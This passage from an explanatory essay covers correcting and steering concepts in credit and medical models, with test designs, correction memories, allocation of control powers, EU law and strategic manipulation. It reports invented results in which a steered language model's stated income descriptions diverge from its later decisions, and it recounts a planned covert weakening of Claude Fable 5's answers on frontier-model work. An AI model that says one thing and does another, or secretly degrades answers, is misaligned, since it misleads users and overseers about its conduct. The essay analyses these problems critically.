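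A builder should therefore derive vectors from decisions where possible, and judge a correction by the model's later decisions. For the translator, the builder should measure whether the model recommends approving or refusing her application, since a kinder description of her income won't get her the loan.

### A test with 200 applications

The bank can check for all these failures with 200 past applications in which the model got "steady income" wrong. Staff should find these by picking applications at random and checking the documents, because a sample drawn from complaints would leave out errors that nobody noticed. If the model is wrong about one applicant in ten, they will need to check about 2,000. The 200 should include errors in both directions, so that a control that simply makes the model more generous can't pass.

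Before the test, the bank decides how large a change in the approval estimate counts as real (here, 5 percentage points) and which results would stop deployment. If the model is a language model, the bank can calculate the estimate from the probabilities of the words "approve" and "refuse", which avoids random differences between answers.

1. **Correct the concept.** Staff enter the documented value, rerun the model and count how often the estimate moves as intended. They then correct the other concepts one at a time, in several orders, and check whether any step makes the estimates less accurate. Repayment records can serve for this, but only for loans that the bank granted.
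2. **Edit something irrelevant.** In the classifier, they change a concept that shouldn't matter, such as "receives paper statements". In the language model, they add random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. If these edits work nearly as well as the correction, the model is probably reacting to the disturbance.
3. **Hold the concepts fixed and vary the input.** Staff first change only the postcode and see whether the predicted "high debt" changes. Then they set every concept by hand and change the postcode again. If the estimate still moves, information is getting around the concepts. They should also swap the remaining data of applicants whose documented concepts match, which can expose leaks that nobody suspected.
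4. **Check unrelated tasks.** With steering on, the language model does 200 other jobs, such as calculating instalments, summarising complaints and refusing to reveal another customer's data.
5. **Continue the conversation and let the model act.** After five more turns, the model fills in the decision form in a test copy of the bank's system. Staff compare the form with what the model says about the applicant's income.

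The table gives invented results for a classifier and a language model, with limits a bank might set. All counts are out of 200.

| Check | Classifier | Language model | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction moves the estimate as intended | 184 | 121 | Below 170 |
| Irrelevant edit moves it the same way | 3 | 46 | Above 20 |
| Postcode changes the predicted "high debt" | 88 | – | Above 0 |
| Postcode changes the estimate, with the correction in place | 0 | 27 | Above 0 |
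| Unrelated tasks done correctly, before and after steering | – | 190, then 176 | Falls by more than 4 |
| Description of income matches the correction | – | 188 | No limit |
| Decision form matches the correction after five turns | – | 84 | Below 170 |

The classifier responds well to corrections. In the 16 cases that didn't count, the estimate was already so close to 0% or 100% that it couldn't move by 5 points. But the classifier's debt value contains information about postcode, so the bank should retrain g and f independently and repeat the test. The language model fails every check that has a limit. Its descriptions are the most misleading result, because a bank that looked only at them would think the correction had worked in 94% of cases.

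Some results should stop deployment whatever the overall score, including any sign that a characteristic the bank has promised to ignore affects the estimate, estimates that repeatedly move in the wrong direction for one group of applicants, and any new tendency to reveal private data. A weak correction is less serious. The bank could still offer it if it tells the applicant beforehand that the correction is unlikely to change the result.

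Even if a failure never occurs in 200 randomly chosen cases, its true rate could still be about 1.5%. If only 20 of the applicants were freelancers, the failure rate for freelancers could be as high as 14%, so the bank should test more of them. The swaps can expose only leaks that affect the applicants tested, and a concept that the bank has removed may still influence the model through other concepts.

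The test also takes the right value from documents that staff have checked, so it can't show whether an officer would have noticed the error or whether an applicant's evidence is genuine. Because a vector can behave differently in another model or at another strength, the bank has to rerun the test whenever it changes either.

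## Applying a correction to later cases

Suppose an officer corrects the translator's "steady income" and the bank approves her loan. A week later, an illustrator with the same pattern of payments applies, and the model makes the same mistake about him, because an ordinary concept intervention changes one output and leaves the model as it was. If the translator applies again next year, she will have to prove her income again. Koh and colleagues left open how models might learn from interventions to avoid similar mistakes later.

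A bank can choose how far a correction reaches:

- This case only: the corrected value applies to the current application.
- This person: the bank saves the value and uses it when she applies again.
- Similar cases: the system also applies it to other applicants who resemble her.
- Everyone: the bank changes the model, for example by removing a concept.

A wider reach saves more work, but it also spreads a wrong correction further.

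### Saving a correction for the same person

Recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, already save corrections for millions of people. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi et al., 2026) describes the system that Meta uses on Instagram and Facebook. It infers a user's interests from her activity and lists some of them in words, and she can add or remove entries. The system stores her edits separately from its own inferences and gives them priority, so a later inference can't undo them. Inferred interests may expire as the evidence for them fades, but her edits last until she changes them.

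Users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed but weren't interested in. When users added interests, 79.6% of the new ones led to a matching video the same day. Removing an interest was less reliable because related videos could still appear. Demoting similar videos as well made removed interests reappear 11.8% less often on the same day and 24.0% less often after 28 days.

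The bank should also store corrections separately from the model's own table of values. If it overwrote the translator's 0.2 in that table, the next monthly update could restore the mistake.

It's less clear how much lasting edits help. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* cites a recommender whose recommendations improved by 20–47% when users edited concepts. The original paper, *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023), measured something narrower. Twenty computer science researchers received lists of papers based on a profile of concepts and saved the papers they wanted to read. They then selected or excluded concepts and got new lists. The table shows three scores for how near the top the saved papers were, where 100 is best.

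| Score | First list | After changes | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the first saved paper | 70.8 | 90.0 | 27% |
| Ranking of the top 5 | 50.9 | 74.8 | 47% |
| Ranking of the top 20 | 71.7 | 86.2 | 20% |

Participants corrected their profiles before they saw the first list, deleting about five concepts each and adding about one. The gains therefore come mainly from choosing what to focus on, not from fixing errors. A comparison system that only let people exclude papers gained 18–40%, and the two systems' gains did not differ significantly. Each participant had only one session of about an hour, so the study couldn't test whether a saved edit still helps a month later.

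Editing one preference could also disturb others, especially if the profile is written as text. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) tested this with simulated edits to clothes shoppers' preferred colours and categories. Two language models judged that at least 98% of the edits left the other preferences unchanged.

### What a language model remembers

Language models mostly save corrections as written notes, not as changes to their activations. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes several earlier systems that store users' corrections and reuse them on similar requests without retraining. *MindMemOS* (2026) also decides which corrections to keep, turning each one into an instruction to add, update or delete a note, or to do nothing. It keeps corrections that matter only to the current task out of lasting memory. For example, "use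 her yearly totals in this letter" should be dropped once the letter is finished, but "her yearly income is steady" may be worth saving.

It is easier to keep a doubtful claim out of an assistant's notes than to remove it later. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested personal assistants that had saved users' false claims. One assistant failed on 36.3% of later requests in the same field when the claims went uncorrected. Taking the claim back in conversation lowered this only to 33.6%, telling the assistant to edit its notes lowered it to 30.3%, and downgrading all the notes lowered it to 27.8%. After two rounds of editing, about three quarters of the false claims were still in the notes. One strong instruction before the assistant wrote to memory worked as well as those two rounds.

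A model can still answer wrongly after reading a correct note. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports on 328 questions that a model got wrong when it read outdated text. The model still got 100 of them wrong when it read only the corrected text. A bank that saves a new note about the translator should therefore delete the old one and check the next recommendation.

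### Reusing a correction in similar cases

Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, add a memory to a concept bottleneck model without changing g or f. It works in four steps:

1. When a person corrects a case, the system saves the corrected values and the case's *encoding*, the list of numbers that enters the last layer of g.
2. When a new case arrives, the system finds the saved encoding closest to the new one.
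3. If the distance between them is below a threshold, the system copies the saved correction into the new case. Otherwise it keeps g's values.
4. f computes the output as usual.

To set the threshold, the researchers looked for the largest distance at which reusing corrections did not lower the model's overall accuracy.

They tested the memory on images of birds and digits. In the digit task, the concept is the digit itself, and the model classifies it as odd or even. They simulated all the corrections from true labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Matched cases" are those in which the system reused a correction.

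| Task | No memory | With memory | Retrained on the corrected cases | Matched cases, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered bird photographs | 64.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 5.0, then 88.7 |
| Digits, with few nines in training | 91.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 | 22.5, then 93.7 |
| Digits with misleading colours | 68.6 | 74.9 | 88.1 | 20.1, then 85.9 |

The bird test was easy because the new photographs were blurred, noisy or otherwise altered copies of the ones in memory. The digit tests are better evidence, since the images were new and the model kept making the same kind of mistake. In a harder test, a model trained on handwritten digits had to classify digits from another dataset, SVHN. The memory raised its accuracy from 51.0% to 57.3%, but about four in ten matched cases were still wrong.

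The memory also missed 64% to 87% of the model's mistakes, depending on the task, and reused corrections in 0.8% to 3.2% of the cases the model had got right. Suppose a bank's model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants, and the memory misses 70% of those mistakes and wrongly matches 1% of the other cases. The memory would reuse a correction for 30 applicants who may need one and 9 who don't. When a model's few remaining mistakes had nothing in common, as on the ordinary digits, the memory found no matches, so it changed nothing.

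### When two applicants only look alike

The encodings come from g, the same network that made the error about the translator. If g can't distinguish irregular payments from an unsteady income, its encodings may not either. The distances in this example are invented, and the threshold is 1.

| Applicant | Payments | Yearly income | Distance from the translator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrator | Irregular | Steady for five years | 0.6 | Correctly set to "steady" |
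| Courier | Irregular | Halved in two years | 0.5 | Wrongly set to "steady" |
| Teacher | Monthly | Steady for ten years | 4.2 | No change |

Any threshold that helped the illustrator would also give the courier a value he shouldn't have, and he might then get a loan he can't repay. Steinmann and colleagues' method doesn't prevent this, because it sets the threshold to protect overall accuracy, not each applicant. They also found that accuracy on matched cases fell as the memory grew, since more saved cases allow more wrong matches.

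A written condition can separate the two freelancers. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), a memory for language-model agents, saves each correction with the evidence for it and the conditions under which it applies. The system uses similarity only to find possible corrections, then checks their conditions before offering one for reuse. For example, a correction to a database query that missed a boundary value applies only if the new request includes the boundary, as "at least" does. The bank's condition could be the 15% definition of steady income suggested earlier, which the illustrator meets and the courier doesn't.

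COUNTERMEM also saves a correction only if the corrected action scores better than the original from the same starting point. A bank can't easily run that check, because it may take years to learn whether someone repays a loan.

A safer use of the memory is to flag cases for a person to check. Steinmann and colleagues compared this with flagging cases the model was unsure about. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance, the memory scored 83.4 on the digits with misleading colours, against 65.7 for the model's own uncertainty. The two were about equal on ordinary bird photographs, and the memory did much worse on ordinary digits (64.6 against 93.3). Combining the two methods did at least as well as the better one alone on all four tasks where they tried it. The memory could flag the illustrator even if the model were confident about him, because he resembles someone the model had misjudged.

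### Changing the model for everyone

If the model keeps making the same mistake, the bank should repair it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers to repair nine image classifiers whose training data contained a misleading pattern. For one classifier, every training photograph of a keyboard also showed a cat, but the test photographs did not. Participants saw the ten concepts that counted most in favour of the affected class and removed those that seemed irrelevant. They didn't know what the pattern was or whether their changes helped.

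| Version of the model | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.0% |
| Same number of concepts removed at random | 60.4% |
| Concepts removed by participants | 71.9% |
| Concepts removed in the order that helped most on the test data | 74.0% |
| Retrained on examples like the test data | 82.4% |

Participants removed between three and four concepts per model and took about 34 seconds. Their edits achieved nearly half the gain from retraining and needed no new data, unlike the last two methods. All 30 participants improved the average accuracy, but only eight improved every model. The figures cover only the affected class, so they don't show whether other classes got worse. It is also much easier to see that a cat is irrelevant to a keyboard than to judge whether a bank gives credit history too much weight.

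As with "born abroad", removing a concept can leave its influence in place, even after retraining. To reduce that influence, Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, first change how much each training example counts, so that the removed concept no longer helps to predict the answer. Their method, CBDebug, makes a copy of the data with the answers shuffled, and trains a classifier to estimate the probability η that an example comes from the shuffled copy. Each example then gets the weight

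u = η / (1 − η)

An example with η = 0.75 counts three times as much as one with η = 0.5. In bird photographs, a waterbird on grass would count for more than one on a beach. CBDebug also alters some of the images before retraining. It improved accuracy by up to 26% in the group where the original model did worst. For the bank, the same weighting would give more influence to past borrowers who were born abroad and repaid. That should make the model less likely to use credit history as a substitute, but Enouen and Galhotra tested only image classifiers.

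### How much evidence each reach needs

The evidence for a correction should cover everyone whose result it can change. The translator's tax returns show that her own income is steady, but they say nothing about the illustrator's. A bank could use these rules:

| Reach | Evidence | Review | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| This case | A document that supports the value | One officer | When the case closes |
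| This person | The same document, with the period it covers | One officer, and the applicant can see the saved value | When the next tax return is due |
| Similar cases | Several documented cases and a written condition | A second officer, a test on past cases that include lookalikes, and a check of each new applicant's documents | After a year, or when g changes |
| Everyone | The same error in a random sample of applications | The full test with 200 applications, with separate results for each group | When the bank replaces the model |

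A preference can stay in place until the person changes it, as on Instagram, but a correction to a fact such as income needs an expiry date. When the translator's correction expires, the system should ask an officer to check her income again, because silently going back to g's value would bring back the original mistake.

The bank should save a correction only after the officer confirms it, because people sometimes undo their changes. In the studies by Furby and colleagues, doctors reversed 11 of 93 changes and Blackjack players reversed 60 of 243. Each saved record should include the old and new values, the evidence, the date, the officer, any condition for reuse and the model version.

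The version matters because retraining g changes the encodings. Distances between old and new encodings then mean little, so the bank has to re-encode the saved cases and choose a new threshold. It should also keep the previous weights of f whenever it changes the model for everyone, so it can restore them.

Undoing a correction is easier when it is stored in a memory than when the model has been retrained on it. Steinmann and colleagues point out that people can inspect a memory and remove a wrong entry, whereas retraining builds the correction into the model's weights. But deleting the entry doesn't change decisions the bank has already made using it. If the translator's tax returns turn out to belong to someone else, the bank needs a list of every application that reused her correction. It should then check those applicants' own documents, because the illustrator's income may be steady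 even if the translator's is not.

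## Deciding who may change what

The powers to challenge a value, change it and limit what can be entered can belong to different people. The translator complained that her value for "steady income" was wrong, an officer accepted her tax returns and set it to "yes", and the bank had decided that officers could enter only "yes", "no" or "can't tell".

### Six powers and five parties

A builder can separate six powers over a concept:

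- *Seeing*: learning the model's value and the evidence behind it.
- *Disputing*: saying that the value is wrong, which obliges someone to check it.
- *Proposing*: offering another value, with evidence, for someone else to accept or reject.
- *Overriding*: putting a new value into effect.
- *Excluding*: taking the concept out of the calculation.
- *Setting the range*: deciding which values people may enter, or how strongly they may steer.

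The table lists a suggested holder for each power in decisions like the translator's, where one person operates the model and another is affected by the result. The independent reviewer is someone who doesn't work for the bank or the developer, such as a financial ombudsman.

| Power | Developer | Deployer | Assisted user | Decision subject | Independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See | Test data only | All values | Values in her own cases | All values about herself | Any value |
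| Dispute | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Propose | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, with evidence | Yes |
| Override | No | Through trained staff | Yes, with a recorded reason | Preferences only | Yes, on appeal |
| Exclude | Provides the means | Yes, after testing | No | May request it | May order it |
| Set the range | Technical limits | Narrower limits for its own use | No | May object | May order a change |

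One reason to split a correction between two people is that they know different things. The translator has the documents about her income, and the officer knows what the bank means by "steady". The developer has neither piece of information, but it has tested what happens when someone changes the value, so it should set technical limits such as the maximum steering strength.

What each party may do should also depend on what it stands to gain. The translator would gain from "steady", so she can propose the value but not put it into effect. An officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans she sells would gain too, so a colleague should confirm her overrides. The bank has a reason to want fewer complaints, since each one takes staff time, so it shouldn't be able to refuse to open a dispute.

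Some changes affect many more people than others. Correcting the translator's income mainly affects her and the bank, but excluding a concept changes the estimates of other applicants, raising some and lowering others. An officer who excluded "high debt" for a single applicant would give that person an advantage over others with the same debts. The bank as a whole should therefore decide whether to exclude a concept, after the tests described earlier.

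Finally, whoever overrides a value should be accountable for it. The officer answers to the bank, and the bank answers to its regulator and the courts. The developer usually has a contract with the bank but not with the translator, which is a good reason to keep the developer out of individual cases.

### Applicants, professionals or developers

Researchers on contestable AI want the people a system affects to be able to challenge it. In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) combine earlier work into a framework that includes explanations, requests for human review, interactive control over decisions, and tools that let decision subjects or outsiders examine the system. They want people to be able to object both while designers are building the system and after it makes a decision.

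The practical case for this view is that affected people notice errors that nobody else looks for. People who have to live with a decision also have a moral claim to be heard before it becomes final, whether or not hearing them improves accuracy.

A system that relies on complaints helps people who have the time, language skills and confidence to complain. If a model has the same wrong value for 100 freelancers and five dispute it, the other 95 values stay wrong. There is also little evidence on how well people correct the concepts a model uses to make decisions about them.

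Others would give control to trained professionals. *Shaping Our Tools* (Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan, 2020) argues that professionals such as lawyers should be able to question and shape the systems they use, because an explanation alone leaves them passive. A dermatologist has seen thousands of moles, applies the same definitions to every patient and can lose her licence. But training doesn't guarantee useful corrections, as Furby and colleagues found with their dermatologists. Professionals also answer to employers, so a loan officer may hesitate to override a model her manager has just bought.

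The argument for letting developers fix limits is that some changes affect people who neither use the model nor have their cases assessed by it. Someone who steers a chatbot towards helping with a cyberattack harms strangers, and neither that user nor the company that deployed the chatbot can speak for them. The developer can also test for side effects across many uses, which a single bank can't. But developers have their own commercial interests, and most of the people their limits affect have no way to hold them to account.

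Affected people have the best claim to see and dispute the model's concepts and to propose changes, while professionals have the best claim to override, and developers to set the outer limits. The hardest disagreement is about what happens when the officer rejects or never answers the translator's proposal. An advocate of contestable AI could fairly object that a bank employee then has the final say.

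An appeal to the independent reviewer answers part of that objection. A deadline would help with the rest. If the bank hasn't answered within, say, ten working days, the disputed value should become "unknown" instead of staying as it was. Suppose 60% of past applicants had steady incomes. In the earlier example, the translator's approval estimate is 76% if her income is steady and 30% if it isn't, so treating the value as unknown gives

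0.6 × 76% + 0.4 × 30% = 58%

Her original estimate was 39%. Some applicants might dispute a correct value to get a delay, but the bank can prevent that by answering on time.

### When a control shifts the blame

A control can also make its users responsible for mistakes they had little chance of preventing. Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver; similarly, the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

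Suppose the bank gives its officers six minutes per application and a screen with thirty concept values. That leaves twelve seconds for each value, even if the officer does nothing else. When a wrong value leads to a wrongful refusal, the bank can point to the log and say the officer had the power to correct it. It could say much the same to the translator, who had a "dispute" button and didn't press it.

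*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Green concludes that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. He would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the planned oversight works. For a concept control, the agency would have to test whether officers find wrong values in the time they have.

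Officers also risk more by changing a value than by leaving it alone. If an officer overrides a value and the borrower defaults, the default appears in the bank's records. If she leaves a wrong value in place and the bank refuses a good applicant, the records don't show the mistake, because that applicant never gets the chance to repay. An officer who wants to stay out of trouble will learn not to use the control. The bank can counter this by auditing a random sample of the values officers left alone, as well as those they changed.

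It should also settle in advance who answers for which failure:

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The value was wrong and nobody disputed it | The bank |
| The officer ignored good evidence | The bank to the applicant, and the officer to the bank |
| The applicant supplied a forged document | The applicant |
| The officer entered the right value, but the model didn't respond as it should | The bank to the applicant, and the developer to the bank |
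| A limit on the range blocked the right value | Whoever set the limit |

Not using a control should never count against an applicant. The bank chose the model and profits from it, so the bank should remain responsible for getting the model's values right even when applicants have a right to dispute them.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 showed what can happen when a developer sets limits that users can't see. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a language model for general use. It has added safeguards but the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. If a request triggered the cybersecurity or biology safeguards, an older model answered instead and the user got a notice.

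For requests about building frontier language models, such as designing training infrastructure, Anthropic had instead planned for Fable to answer less effectively without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage from the 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. The possible methods included changing the prompt, adding steering vectors and retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

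Anthropic had separate reasons for limiting these answers and for hiding the limits. The revised *System Card* (2026) still gives the reasons for the limits. The company worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious that risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the most likely to ignore the terms.

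*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* quotes a statement from Anthropic's developer account on why the company hid the safeguards. According to the statement, people can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly, release the model sooner and interfere with fewer harmless requests.

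The criticism came within hours. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "shockingly hostile" to weaken answers without telling the user. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, objected that Anthropic was misleading its users and that the measure seemed to protect the company's market position more than anyone's safety. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible safeguard, as it had for cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power.

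By 10 June, Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible. The system card's changelog records the new design on 11 June. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now goes to an Opus model and the user learns which model answered. Developers who connect to Claude directly get a refusal with a stated reason by default. The limits remain, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it improved the detection.

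Anthropic had disclosed the policy on the day of release but had not planned to tell users when it affected them. A researcher who got a poor answer from Fable could not have known whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened it. If the system had misjudged her request, she would have had nothing specific to dispute. The 0.03% estimate wouldn't have helped, because she couldn't have checked it or found out whether it included her.

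Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, takes Anthropic's reasons for hiding Fable's limits seriously but still calls the decision unacceptable. A notice does help attackers, because they learn each time whether they have triggered the safeguard. But hidden limits also make people suspicious of many requests that weren't affected. He would rather have a visible switch to a weaker model in 0.3% of cases than a hidden change in 0.03% that makes people doubt 3% of their requests. He also points out that every AI company trains its models to inhibit some answers in ways users can't see, so the dispute is partly about degree. That is true, but general training applies to everyone's requests alike, while Fable's hidden limits would have singled out particular requests for worse answers.

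The case also shows a weakness in voluntary disclosure. Critics knew about the limits because Anthropic had described them, and a company that kept quiet might have avoided the criticism. This is a strong argument for letting an independent reviewer inspect a developer's limits, including any it would rather not publish. Hidden changes can also have unintended effects. According to the revised card, early prototypes of these safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures.

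A bank could do something similar by capping "steady income" at 0.6 for all freelancers and mentioning the cap only in its terms and conditions. The officer would enter "yes" for the translator and get an estimate of 59% instead of 76%, with no explanation. Such a cap might be justified, but the screen should show that it applied, and the translator should be able to challenge it.

### What European law requires

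The most relevant European Union laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, and the AI Act. None of the four provisions in the table gives anyone an explicit right to change a concept inside a model.

| Provision | What it requires | In force at the end of 2026? | Does it reach internal concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 16 | Correcting inaccurate personal data and completing incomplete data | Yes | Probably, if the bank records the value in her file |
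| GDPR, Article 22 | Safeguards for significant decisions that are fully automated, usually including human intervention and a right to contest them | Yes | Only indirectly, through the decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people oversee high-risk systems | No | No, it concerns the system's operation and output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of a decision | Formally yes, but its effect is in doubt | An explanation could mention them, but there is no right to change them |

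Article 16 of the GDPR is the closest thing to a right to correct a concept. In joint guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that it covers a person's profile or score as well as the data used to produce it. But they also gave the example of a patient whom a computer places in a group at high risk of heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily inaccurate if he never develops the disease, because it gives only a probability. He can still add a statement of his own.

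The translator's position therefore depends on what the bank has recorded. If it has recorded "income: unsteady", that is false and she can have it corrected. If it has recorded "estimated probability of steady income: 0.2", the bank could reply that this is a fair estimate for accounts like hers. She could then ask the bank to add her yearly totals. Article 16 doesn't expressly require the bank to run the model again, and it is unclear whether the article covers unlabelled activations that nobody stores or reads.

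Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The bank doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an officer click "confirm", because the 2018 guidelines require the officer's involvement to be meaningful. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

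A second judgment helps users see how a model reached its result. In February 2025, the court ruled on the case of a woman in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data. A formula alone would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A bank that can show the translator that correcting "steady income" moves her estimate from 39% to 76% is well placed to give such an explanation.

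Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A bank could meet the requirement on reversing output with a button that overrules a loan refusal, without showing anyone the model's concepts. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

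It is harder to tell whether Article 86 applies yet. It gives someone a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, it can apply when a person made the final decision. The 2026 regulation didn't postpone Article 86, so the general start date of 2 August 2026 applies. But the same regulation exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If that exemption covers Article 86, a bank using a credit model in December 2026 doesn't yet owe anyone an explanation under it. The courts haven't settled the point, so the translator would do better to rely on the GDPR.

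If her loan is a consumer loan rather than a business loan, she may have a stronger right. Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, people can request human intervention when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. They can get an explanation, give their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The directive doesn't oblige the lender to let anyone edit a concept, but a concept control would be a practical way to carry out the review.

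### A loan, a skin diagnosis and a chatbot

Who may change what depends on who has the evidence and who bears the harm. The next table applies this to the translator's loan, a model that helps a dermatologist recognise melanoma, and a chatbot's model of its user.

| Power | Loan: "steady income" | Skin diagnosis: "irregular border" | Chatbot: "socioeconomic status" |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Translator and officer | Dermatologist and patient | The user only |
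| Dispute | Translator or officer | Patient or any treating doctor | The user |
| Propose | Translator, with tax returns | Patient or another doctor | Not needed |
| Override | Officer, or the ombudsman on appeal | Dermatologist | The user |
| Exclude | Bank, after testing | Hospital and developer, after testing | The user |
| Set the range | Bank, within the developer's limits | Developer, with stricter rules from the hospital | Developer, with a visible notice |

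A loan officer who rejects the translator's tax returns has to say why, and the translator can appeal. Neither of them can exclude the concept or change its definition for this application alone.

In the skin diagnosis example, who should correct the model depends on the concept. A patient usually can't judge whether a mole's border is irregular, but he may be the only one who knows that it has grown since spring. The model should let him supply the mole's history and let the dermatologist judge its appearance. The hospital might stop the model from using a concept such as "ruler in the photograph", because doctors are more likely to measure moles that already worry them.

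Lowering the melanoma estimate by mistake may also do more harm than raising it by mistake, because it may leave a cancer untreated rather than lead to an unnecessary biopsy. One dermatologist should be able to make a correction that raises the estimate, but a second should confirm any correction that lowers it below the hospital's threshold for a biopsy.

The law offers this patient less than it offers the translator. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that the high-risk rules won't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028. The European Commission can also limit some of those rules, including Article 14, where medical device law protects patients equally well. This power comes from a new paragraph in the official text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. Article 86 doesn't cover a system that is high-risk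 only because it is a medical device.

A chatbot's user is also the person the concept describes, so a wrong value for her socioeconomic status mostly harms her. She should be able to override or exclude it directly, without evidence. Age is an exception, because a 13-year-old who sets it to "adult" may turn off protections meant for children. The developer can reasonably require evidence for that change, but it should tell the user which protections apply and give her a way to dispute a wrong age.

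Deciding who may see the values needs more care in this case than in the other two. If an employer provides the chatbot, the employer is the deployer, and under the loan table it could see every value, including what the model had inferred about its employees' age, education or finances. The employer should see only test results and totals for large groups, and each employee's values should be visible only to her.

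## Preventing misuse of the controls

The participants in the studies described so far had little to gain from entering a wrong value, but a loan applicant can gain a lot. Suppose a photographer asks the same bank for a loan, and the model correctly judges his income to be unsteady. Setting "steady income" to 1 would still raise his approval estimate from 39% to 76%, just as it does for the translator. The bank can't tell his request from hers until someone checks the documents.

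### When a false correction pays

Research on *strategic classification* studies how people change what a model sees about them once they know what it rewards. Whether lying pays for the photographer depends on four quantities:

expected gain = (1 − q) × B − q × F − C

Here B is what the loan is worth to him, q is the chance that the bank detects the lie, F is the penalty if it does, and C is what he spends on faking evidence. The table uses invented numbers, with B = €2,000.

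| What the bank does | q | F | C | Expected gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every claim | 0% | – | €0 | €2,000 |
| Checks one claim in ten | 10% | €1,000 | €0 | €1,700 |
| Checks one claim in ten, with a harsh penalty | 10% | €18,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Asks for tax returns and verifies half of them | 50% | €1,000 | €200 | €300 |
| Gets the figures directly from the tax office | 90% | €1,000 | €200 | −€900 |

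Occasional checks with a modest penalty hardly reduce the incentive to lie. Asking for a tax return helps mainly because the bank can verify it. If the bank didn't, lying would cost the photographer only the €200 for a forged return.

Still, the burden of faking is useful because it doesn't fall on honest applicants. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) describes a 2009 model by Kartik in which lying itself makes the liar worse off, even without checks. In one example, the loss grows with the distance from the truth and is zero for a truthful report. Good evidence requirements work similarly. The translator can download six years of tax returns in a few minutes, while the photographer would have to forge them.

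*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) proves that a bank that never checks anything can remove the incentive to lie only by ignoring whatever applicants say about themselves. That would stop the photographer, but the translator would still be refused. When everyone above a threshold gets the loan, the paper's best policy is to check at random, with equal probability, among all the applicants whose claims could have raised them above it. The bank therefore doesn't need to check an applicant it would have approved anyway, unless her claim also affects her interest rate.

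A bank can also give less weight to information that is easy to fake. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a large field experiment in Kenya in which decision rules that accounted for how hard each behaviour is to manipulate outperformed standard ones. But this approach hurts honest applicants when the information would have helped them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), who make this point in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, prefer to keep the information and check it.

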